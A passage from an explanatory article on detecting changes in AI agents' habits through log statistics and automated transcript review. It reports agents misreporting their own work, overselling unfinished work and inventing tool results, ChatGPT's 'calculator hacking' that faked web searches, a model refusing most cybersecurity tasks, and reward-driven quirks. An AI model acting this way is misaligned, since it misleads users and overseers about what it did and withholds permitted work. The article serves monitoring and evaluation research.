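A confound is something else that changed at the same time and could have produced the same numbers. The most obvious one is the team's work. In February the team ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of the compiler. In early March they moved to ten or more sessions across ten projects, some of which may have called for more editing and less reading. By then 26% of the agent's requests to the model came from subagents, which an agent starts to do part of a job, such as research. If a subagent reads a file and the main agent edits it, a script that treats each log separately will wrongly count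 that as an edit to an unread file. Vanik doesn't explain how his count handled such cases.

Claude Code was changing almost daily too. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) lists new versions on consecutive days in April, and the version number rose from 2.1.101 to 2.1.116 in the ten days between the last two fixes in the postmortem. A new version can change which tool the agent uses to read a file, and a script that counts only one tool would then show a change in the agent's reading when there was none.

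The results also come from one team with unusual habits. The team let agents run unsupervised for half an hour or more and gave them over 5,000 words of standing instructions. According to *Thinking Depth Regression*, users who worked in small, reviewed steps reported few problems. Those users may have had the same agent but given it fewer chances to go wrong.

The weakest figure is the zero before 8 March. Vanik added each phrase to the hook after a specific incident, so the hook couldn't fire before he wrote it. His analysis doesn't give the date he installed it or show that he searched the older messages for the same phrases. That search would have taken minutes and could have turned the zero into evidence. The 173 hits also have no denominator, such as the number of sessions. With several times as many sessions running, the hook would have fired more often even if the agent hadn't changed.

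Claude Opus 4.6 analysed its own logs and wrote the report, which ends with a request to restore the model's ability to think. Counting tool calls is mechanical, so anyone with the logs could check those numbers. But the report's totals are inconsistent. The hook's hits add up to 149 by category and 176 by day, and neither matches the stated total of 173. The report also lists 191,000 lines of merged code for February but only 970,000 tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one). That is about five tokens a line, which is very little for code, so some of the February logs may be missing. Vanik writes that Claude had already deleted his logs for most of January.

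Even so, the change in reading was probably real. The share of edits to unread files rose more than fivefold. The percentages imply about 1,160 edits in the first period and 14,900 in the third, so a rise that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The logs can't show how much of the rise came from Claude and how much from the new projects.

### From a suspicion to a count

The billing developer has far fewer logs, but she can avoid most of these problems by deciding what to count before she looks.

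1. She states the habit in a form that could turn out to be false. "The agent changes code before opening a second file" will do, while "the agent has become lazy" won't.
2. She chooses a sign that a script can count, and something to divide it by. Here she could count the jobs in which the first edit comes before the agent has opened two files, as a share of all jobs that changed code.
3. She chooses a baseline, a period of similar work before some dated event such as a model update. She leaves out the week that made her suspicious, because she noticed it precisely for being bad, and an average week would look better by comparison.
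4. She runs the same script over both periods.
5. She reads a random sample of the hits, and another of the non-hits.

She needs to keep her logs, since Claude Code deletes old ones after a few weeks unless the user changes a setting. She should also note which model, version and effort setting she used in each period. Ready-made software can do some of the counting. SyFI's *TraceLab*, from the University of Washington, shows how often an agent used each tool, but general software won't identify which jobs needed more reading.

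If her work has changed as much as Laurenzo and Vanik's did, she can rerun some old jobs instead. She restores the project to its state before each one, gives the agent the original instruction and counts the same sign. This holds the task constant, but she needs to run each job a few times because the agent won't work in exactly the same way twice.

The fifth step is the easiest to skip. Suppose her script searches 400 jobs and finds 40 hits, or 10%. She reads 20 of the hits and decides that 16 really show the habit, while in the other four the agent was correcting a typing mistake and didn't need a second file. Then she reads 40 of the 360 non-hits and finds 2 cases that the script missed, because the agent had opened a second file that had nothing to do with the change. Her corrected estimate is

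$$40 \times \frac{16}{20} + 360 \times \frac{2}{40} = 32 + 18 = 50$$

or 12.5% of the jobs. The second term is rough, since 2 cases in 40 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 17%. She should do this for both periods, ideally without looking at the dates, because a model update can change how well the sign works.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used this kind of check in *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026). The analysis depended on distinguishing messages typed by people from messages generated by agents. METR spot-checked 100 randomly chosen messages classified as "human-typed" from the most advanced user and found no obvious mistakes. The check didn't cover messages from people that the method had missed.

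*Thinking Depth Regression* reports that Vanik's hook had no false positives, but Vanik doesn't describe checking for them. The hook was built on the assumption that the agent had caused every fault (its correction began "NOTHING IS PRE-EXISTING"), so it couldn't have detected a false positive among the phrases about faults.

### How many responses a comparison takes

Suppose the habit appears in 2% of responses before an update and 5.5% afterwards. The developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise of this size, which statisticians call 80% power. She also wants no more than a 5% chance of announcing a change when there isn't one. The number of responses she needs in each period is roughly

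$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. For this example, $7.84 \times (0.0196 + 0.0520) / 0.035^2$ gives about 460. Other changes need very different numbers:

| Change in the share of responses | Responses needed in each period | Time per period at nine a day |
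|---|---|---|
| 6.2% to 33.7% | 30 | 4 working days |
| 10% to 20% | 200 | 22 working days |
| 2% to 5.5% | 460 | 51 working days |
| 0.1% to 0.275% | 9,600 | Over 4 years |

The first row uses the rates at which Laurenzo and Vanik's agents edited unread files. A change that large would show up within days, even for someone working alone. The last two rows both describe a habit that becomes 2.75 times as common, but detecting the change takes about twenty times as many responses for the rarer habit. This is because she needs about 10 instances from the earlier period and 25 from the later one in both cases, and instances of a rarer habit take longer to collect. By the time she had 9,600 responses from each period, the agent would have changed many times.

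The formula assumes that the cases are independent, but five edits in one job aren't, because an agent that skips the reading before the first edit may well skip it before the others. With $m$ edits per job and a correlation of $\rho$ between them, she needs $1 + (m-1)\rho$ times as many edits. For five edits per job and a correlation of 0.3, she needs 66 edits instead of the 30 in the first row. It's simpler to count each job once.

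Many comparisons will therefore miss real changes in the agent's behaviour. If she finds 2 cases in 100 responses from one period and 5 in 100 from the other, she has learned almost nothing about whether the habit became more common.

### When the count is zero

A count of zero isn't evidence that the habit never occurs. If it occurs in a share $p$ of responses, the chance of seeing no case in $n$ responses is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

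$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Someone who checks $n$ responses and finds no case of a behaviour can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about $3/n$. This is called the rule of three.

If she reads 20 traces in full and never sees the agent skip the project's checks, it could still be skipping them in up to 15% of jobs. METR's 100 messages without a mistake are consistent with an error rate of up to 3%. To be confident that a habit appears in fewer than one response in a thousand, she would need 3,000 responses in which it never appears, or about sixteen months of work.

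The rule works only if she would have recognised every case. A script that searches for "known limitation" can return zero matches in 3,000 responses if the agent writes "expected behaviour" instead. The rule also wouldn't have helped with Vanik's count of zero, because he doesn't report how many messages the hook had checked before 8 March.

### Counting many things at once

Once the script exists, counting twenty signs takes no more effort than counting one. But if she tests each at the 5% level and the agent hasn't changed at all, the chance that at least one appears to have changed is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%, provided the signs are independent. She could easily conclude, wrongly, that the update made the agent overuse the word "robust".

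Laurenzo and Vanik's analysis includes a table of 13 words whose frequency changed in the messages that Vanik typed. The most striking is "simplest", which rose by 642%. The underlying rates imply about 4 uses before 8 March and 18 after. The rise may be real, since Vanik had started to complain about the agent choosing the simplest fix. But in a vocabulary of several thousand words, some will rise as sharply by chance, and the table doesn't show how many words were examined. Similarly, someone who tries ten possible start dates for a decline will probably find one that makes it look sudden.

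The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of signs. With twenty signs, each has to pass at 0.25%, and the developer needs about 870 responses in each period, instead of 460, to detect a rise from 2% to 5.5%. That adds more than two months of work to each period, so she is better off picking the two or three signs that would change how she uses the agent.

She can also search freely for signs in one part of her logs, then test the best candidate on another part she hasn't seen. Vanik built his list of phrases from what the agent wrote in one bad month, so the list was bound to match that month's messages better than earlier ones. To test whether the agent had begun to use these phrases more, he would have needed messages he hadn't used to make the list, such as another team's logs from the same two months.

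## Searching for patterns across many users

If a habit became 2.75 times as common, rising from 0.1% to 0.275% of responses, the billing developer would need more than four years of her own logs to detect the increase. Within weeks of releasing a model, OpenAI found a rise of the same proportion in ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin", because it could search the conversations of a very large number of users.

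### From a few goblins to a count

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, so the company checked the model's responses for verbal tics. OpenAI says a safety researcher who had come across "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to check for those words too. They found that "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT since the release, and "gremlin" 52%.

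Understandably, the rise didn't look especially alarming at the time. With so much data, it was very unlikely to be due to chance, but a new model probably changes the frequency of thousands of words, and most of those changes don't matter.

With GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, users and employees noticed a bigger increase. This time OpenAI compared responses by the personality that users had selected for ChatGPT. One personality, "Nerdy", accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. The ratio of mentions per response, Nerdy against everything else, was

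$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx \frac{26.7}{0.342} \approx 78$$

A Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many goblins, on average, as any other response.

OpenAI doesn't give the actual rates, but suppose one in ten Nerdy responses mentioned a goblin. Someone who read nine of them a day would see a goblin mentioned almost daily, while someone who read as many responses with another personality setting would see one mentioned about every 87 days. The overall rate would be about one response in 270, which matches neither person's experience. The Nerdy user might recognise the habit within a week, but the other user would probably never suspect it.

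### A reward for creature metaphors

The Nerdy instructions explained part of the difference, since they told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". But people who choose such a personality may also talk more about fantasy games, so comparing settings couldn't show why the model mentioned goblins. OpenAI looked for the cause in the model's training.

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many responses, each response is scored, and the model becomes more likely to produce responses like the high-scoring ones. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare responses that mentioned goblins or gremlins with responses to the same task that didn't. This ruled out the subject of the conversation as an explanation. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, the score designed to encourage the Nerdy personality favoured the responses that mentioned the creatures.

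OpenAI applied this score only to responses written under the Nerdy instructions, but as mentions increased in those responses during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in responses without the instructions. Developers also reuse some of a model's responses as examples for later training, so a response that scored well for its playfulness can make the next model more likely to mention goblins. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples it had used to train GPT-5.5. It also identified mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but decided that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

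OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March, removed the score that favoured mentions of creatures, and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Although it never had a Nerdy personality, it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. Employees noticed as soon as they tested it in Codex, so OpenAI added an instruction there to suppress these mentions.

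The comparison within tasks makes OpenAI's explanation fairly convincing, though the company published percentages without the underlying counts and doesn't explain why the score favoured creatures. OpenAI took about four months to get from the first count to the cause. It doesn't say whether anyone split the November count by personality, which might have revealed the cause sooner.

Mentions of goblins are also unusually easy to count, because a search for the word finds them. No single word identifies an agent that edits a file after reading too little, so a person or a language model has to read the transcripts to find that habit.

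### How automated analysis works

Researchers increasingly use language models to read transcripts, which combine the agent's log with everything the user and the agent wrote. Transluce, a research organisation that builds tools for this, notes that one agent transcript can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens. The analysis usually goes like this:

1. People collect the transcripts, remove personal details, and record which model and settings produced each one.
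2. A language model reads each transcript separately and describes what the agent did, with quotations as evidence.
3. A model groups similar descriptions.
4. Software compares how often each group occurs with different models or settings.
5. People read a sample of the transcripts to check the descriptions and the groups.

Suppose a company analyses 10,000 coding sessions. The model writes "changed the rounding function without opening the files that use it" for one session and "edited the login page before looking at the settings it depends on" for another. The grouping step puts both under "edits before reading". The company then finds this group in 12% of sessions with its new model and 5% with the old one, and someone reads 50 of the cases to check whether the label fits.

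Transluce's tool Docent works similarly. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* gives the example of asking, for each transcript, whether the agent tried to open files that don't exist, then grouping the failures by cause.

This procedure does the remembering and comparing that people who skim tend to leave out. But its later steps can only group behaviours that the model describes when it reads the transcripts. The model may treat a one-file edit as normal, just as the developer does, and leave it out of its description.

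### Searching for a known habit

A search is easier when someone already has a habit in mind. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, usually reports the share of tasks an agent solves. Its *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* explains that this figure alone can hide important differences. In one case study, the institute therefore analysed 6,390 transcripts of nine models attempting 71 cybersecurity tasks ten times each.

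Staff first read a sample of failed attempts from ten of the tasks. One model, called B4, seemed to refuse a lot of the work. It typed its refusals into the tool for submitting answers, so they looked like wrong answers in the results. When staff counted, they found that about 30% of B4's transcripts were roughly 800 messages long, and that 95% of the model's messages in them were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 used the submission tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts, or about 85 times per attempt.

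The AI Security Institute couldn't say whether B4 could solve the tasks it had refused. Anyone who saw only the scores would have concluded that B4 was bad at these tasks.

Some habits have no fixed phrase to search for, so the institute had GPT-4.1 check individual messages for a given meaning, such as a claim that the task was impossible. The institute also tested a hunch that one model, A1, used unusually emotional language. About 30% of A1's messages contained emotional or idiomatic language. One was a resignation letter that began "My dearest friend". None of the other models used emotional language.

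Each such check cost about £30 for 90 failed attempts. At that rate, one check of all 6,390 transcripts would cost about £2,100, or probably less, because successful attempts tended to be shorter. An institute could afford that, but a developer with only a vague suspicion hardly could.

Staff spot-checked GPT-4.1's answers but didn't measure how often it was wrong. They found that it worked more reliably on single messages than on whole transcripts. But checking one message at a time can't detect a habit such as editing before reading, which involves the order of several steps.

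Even a well-defined search can find a habit at different rates in different sets of transcripts. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* searched about 8,600 coding transcripts for agents that oversold their success, for example by declaring unfinished work done. It found severe cases in 1.8% of the transcripts from SWE-chat, the public collection of developers' sessions, but in only 0.1% of those from the researchers' own work. The same kind of agent may behave differently with different users and projects, or the two sets may contain different mixes of agents.

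The definition of inaccurate self-reporting matters just as much. Tang and colleagues found about 18 cases per 100 sessions, ten times Transluce's rate for SWE-chat, although SWE-chat supplied over a quarter of the sessions Tang and colleagues studied. Transluce counted only severe cases, while Tang and colleagues counted any false report that drew an objection.

### Discovering an unknown habit

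Searching for a known behaviour, such as overselling, won't reveal an unexpected one, such as mentions of goblins. *Hodoscope* (2026) presents a tool for use before anyone knows what to look for. The tool picks out behaviours for people to examine, without judging whether they are bad. The paper says that Docent and the AI Security Institute's Inspect Scout, by contrast, need an investigator with a particular behaviour in mind. This may overstate the difference, since Transluce also offers Docent as a way to find new behaviours, with a separate function for measuring known ones.

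*Hodoscope* measures success by how many actions a person has to examine before finding the first real problem. This is a sensible measure when human attention is scarce, but it doesn't show how many other problems remain.

Another approach is to compare two models, such as the versions before and after an update. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes one way to do this. Both models answer the same prompts, and a third model reads about 20 pairs of answers and proposes a difference between the two models. A blind test on answers to other prompts then checks the proposal.

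Twenty pairs are enough to show a common habit but not a rare one. If a habit appears in 5% of one model's answers, there is only about an 8% chance that 20 answers will contain at least three cases. The proposing model is then likely to miss the habit for the same reason a person would, because it has read too few answers.

Different methods also find different habits. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compares methods that use a language model to read the answers with methods that examine features inside the models being studied. Reading the answers works better for broad differences such as length or tone, while examining internal features works better for particular words or formatting and so might have been the better way to find the goblins. The paper evaluates only the differences each method proposes, so it can't show how many real ones each method missed.

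### Patterns that aren't there

A model that searches for patterns will also report some that don't exist. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, measured how often this happens. They distinguish a striking example from a pattern, which has to predict how the model being studied will respond to other inputs. For instance, "the model once drew an orange cat" is an example, but "asked for a cat in a kitchen, the model draws an orange one less than 40% of the time" is a pattern that new pictures can prove wrong.

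The false discovery rate is the average share of reported patterns that are false:

$$\text{FDR} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{false patterns reported}}{\max(\text{all patterns reported},\,1)}\right]$$

Madras and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested existing methods that use a language model to search for patterns in another language model or an image generator. The false discovery rate, which is the share of reported patterns that were false, ranged from about 0.4 to 0.95 across the methods.

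They reduced this by dividing the work in two. The searching model used half of its queries to find possible patterns, and a statistical test used the other half to check them on new responses. The test gives each pattern an *e-value*, which works like the winnings from a bet. Someone starts with one dollar and bets that the pattern is real. If it isn't, they will have at most one dollar on average at the end, so a large sum is evidence that it is. With up to $K$ candidate patterns and a target rate of $\alpha$, the method reports the top $k$ patterns for the largest $k$ that satisfies

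$$E_{[k]} \ge \frac{K}{k\,\alpha}$$

where $E_{[k]}$ is the $k$-th largest e-value. For 20 candidates and a target of 10%, a single pattern needs an e-value of at least 200. If five patterns do well, each needs only 40. (In their experiments, Madras and colleagues used a slightly less strict version.)

The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of reporting even one false pattern. This method allows a few false patterns in a long list, which suits a company that will investigate every pattern anyway.

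The method lowered the false discovery rate to about the 10% target but found 36% fewer real patterns with the same number of queries. A newer version recovered some of them by adjusting to the number of patterns it had actually tested. Unless a company can pay for more queries, it therefore has to accept either more false patterns or more missed ones. These experiments didn't cover coding agents in long sessions, where each query would cost far more.

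### Starting from how users react

Another way to narrow the search is to look for conversations that went badly for the user. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. A model searches ChatGPT conversations for users whose mood got worse, then assesses whether ChatGPT caused this. Another step groups the results by theme.

In one conversation, the user made an ambiguous request for an Excel macro to delete selected data, and ChatGPT wrote code that deleted entire rows. The mistake became clear only when the user, having lost all their data, replied in annoyance. In another, ChatGPT ended eight messages in a row by asking whether to take the obvious next step. Each question was harmless alone, and the model recognised the repetition after the user asked ChatGPT to stop.

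More capable models did this job better. GPT-5 found more of the real problems than the older o3 and o1 models, and its ratings of their severity were closer to those of human experts. The test set contained an unusually high share of problems, so these results don't show how many false alarms GPT-5 would raise in ordinary conversations.

Conversations in which the user's mood got worse were about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for model behaviour. They are a good place to start looking, but most violations could still be in other conversations. If the mood got worse in 10% of conversations, and violations were twice as common in that group as in the rest, the group would contain $0.2/(0.2+0.9)$, or 18%, of the conversations with violations. The other 82% would never reach the model that looks for causes.

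A habit that nobody notices is even harder to find this way. If an agent reads too few files in 5% of sessions and users don't react, the habit will appear in about 5% of the sessions that went badly and about 5% of those that went well. The model might happen to describe it while looking into something else, but the users' moods wouldn't draw attention to it.

Sheahan reports that the model sometimes found problems that users seemed unable to perceive, though luck played a part in one example. A user had asked ChatGPT to polish a message begging someone for a gift card, possibly as part of a scam. The system flagged the conversation because the user mentioned their own distress in the message, and the model considered the possible scam only after that.

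Flattery is even harder to find by searching for unhappy users, because it can improve the user's mood. Such a search would have favoured the conversations in which GPT-4o flattered least, whereas the designers who tested the model at least felt that something was off.

Tang and colleagues accepted a similar limit by counting only problems that developers objected to, and they note that the missing cases aren't random. A developer may fix a small bug in the editor without complaining, but will probably object if the agent ignores an instruction.

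This makes their trends hard to interpret. From February 2025 to April 2026, the number of problems per user message fell, while ignored instructions and inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of those problems. The agents may have improved more at writing code than at following instructions and reporting honestly. But developers may also have stopped mentioning small bugs, or become quicker to spot false reports.

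### A browser used as a calculator

OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a habit that users could hardly have complained about. In "calculator hacking", the model used its browser tool to do a sum while behaving as though it had searched the web. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.4 Thinking lists this among deceptive behaviours as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations".

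A user who gets a correct answer may reasonably assume that the model looked something up. They would find out otherwise only by reading what the model typed into the browser.

The habit began with GPT-5.1. OpenAI measured it in 11.0 of every 100,000 turns with GPT-5.2 and 35.2 with GPT-5.4. At the higher rate, someone with nine turns a day would see it about once in 316 working days, so most users probably never saw it twice.

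Williams and colleagues tested whether an automated audit could have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 was released. They took real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user message, and had GPT-5.1 write the next response. The billing developer could do something similar on a small scale by rerunning old jobs. A model then searched the new responses for kinds of misbehaviour that weren't yet on OpenAI's list. The audit found calculator hacking.

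This result is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew about the habit when it ran the test. Williams and colleagues call the result limited evidence, based on one fairly common behaviour.

The method was much worse at predicting how common the habit would be. It forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.4, about 21 times too few, which was the largest error among 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Most of the error seems to have come from differences between the test environment and the real product. A habit that involves tools is harder to reproduce than a habit of wording, because the model's behaviour depends on what the tools return. For the kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by at least half between models, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time.

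The same measurements show how much can change without a user being able to tell. Cases of the model misstating or inventing tool results rose from 65 per 100,000 turns with GPT-5.2 to 207 with GPT-5.4. To detect this increase in her logs, with the same standards as before, the billing developer would need about 10,600 responses from each model. At nine a day, that is nearly five years of work per model. OpenAI had about 200,000 conversations with GPT-5.2 and 700,000 with GPT-5.4.

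Williams and colleagues say that calculator hacking was the only significant new misalignment they know of in ChatGPT traffic with these models. During the same months, ChatGPT was also mentioning goblins more and more often. Those mentions don't count as misalignment because they are harmless, and an audit that looks only for misbehaviour will miss harmless quirks. But OpenAI traced the goblins to a flaw in training that could just as well have encouraged something worse, so audits may be worth extending to quirks.

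### When the reviewing model is wrong

Automated analysis depends on models that also make mistakes. In Tang and colleagues' study, a model flagged 29,896 possible problems on its first pass. The same model then checked whether the conversation supported each one, and kept 16,118 (54%).

Of the rejected claims, 42% were about something the developer hadn't complained about or didn't match the evidence. The other 58% were unsupported conclusions about things the recorded conversation didn't show. For instance, the model claimed that the agent hadn't done a task when the agent might have done it outside that conversation.

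The second pass seems to have worked well. Two experts checked 200 of the remaining claims and judged 93% of them correct. The second pass depended on detailed instructions. When the researchers removed the descriptions of typical mistakes, the model accepted more claims. They read 30 of these additional claims, and 27 were false.

The model also read only part of the agents' output, because the researchers cut the middle out of long agent turns to save space. They kept the beginning and end of each, up to a limit of 500 to 5,000 characters per turn depending on the length of the session. When they reran 30 sessions without the cuts, they found largely the same problems, with an overlap of 82%. That is reassuring for problems that developers complained about, because the researchers kept every user message in full. It is weaker evidence about working habits, which are most visible in the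 middle of a long turn.

False positives are a bigger problem when the habit is rare. Suppose a habit appears in 100 of 100,000 responses, and the reviewing model catches 90% of real cases but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will flag 90 real cases and 999 false ones, so only about 8% of the flagged responses will contain the habit. A company can still compare two models this way if false positives are equally common for both. But an update that changes the style of the responses may also change how often the reviewing model makes mistakes.

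The reviewing model may also miss the same problems as the agent. OpenAI used GPT-5 to grade other models in the GPT-5 series, and a model that overuses a phrase may not flag it as odd in another model's writing. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a related problem when their model judged agents' claims too leniently.

Using several reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, has several models read each transcript and give a confidence score from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. In its published results, CAISI counted a problem when the average confidence was at least 5. Three reviewers who each miss 20% of cases will all miss the same case only 0.8% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but 20% of the time if they all overlook the same kind of case.

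Tang and colleagues used a model from another company, Claude Opus 4.8, to rerun their analysis of 500 sessions. It found 362 problems, of broadly the same kinds as the 340 that GPT-5.4 found. This makes it less likely that one model's quirks shaped the results, but both models could still make the same mistakes about what counts as normal work. To check, people have to read some of the transcripts, including some in which the models found nothing. The message numbers that CAISI asks for make part of this work quicker, because a person can go straight to the evidence for a claim.

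### Who can search the conversations

The provider has most of the data but can't use all of it. For their study of ChatGPT, Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and they removed identifying details automatically. They left out temporary chats, ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, conversations with attached files, and everything from Codex.

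These exclusions protect people's privacy, and the files were missing because of a technical limitation. But together these gaps remove much of the work in which an agent's habits matter most. If an agent reads too little before it edits a company's code, a search of ordinary chats won't show it. OpenAI separately studied about 120,000 Codex sessions from its own employees, who probably use the agent differently from someone who maintains billing software at a small firm.

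Outside researchers have much less to work with. Williams and colleagues tried their method on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The method's estimates were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. When predicting which of two models would misbehave more, it was right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is useful for a free dataset, but WildChat contains chats, so the result may not apply to agents.

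Researchers can study public coding-agent sessions, such as those Tang and colleagues used from 1,639 projects. The developers who chose to publish them probably aren't typical. Outsiders also can't see most of the settings that providers can compare. Nobody outside OpenAI could have discovered, or can now check, that 2.5% of responses contained two thirds of the mentions of goblins.

The provider therefore decides which habits to count and which results to publish. It may have little reason to look for a habit that users like or don't notice, or to publicise one that makes its product look bad. OpenAI did report the goblin case and calculator hacking publicly, but outsiders can't tell what else it has found.

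Users still have some influence over what providers look for. The goblin count began with complaints about overfamiliarity and a few examples that one researcher remembered. A report from the billing developer that "the agent has become careless" would be hard to act on. If she writes that the agent has changed code before opening a second file in 30 of 100 jobs since the last update, up from 10, the provider can search for that pattern in other users' sessions.
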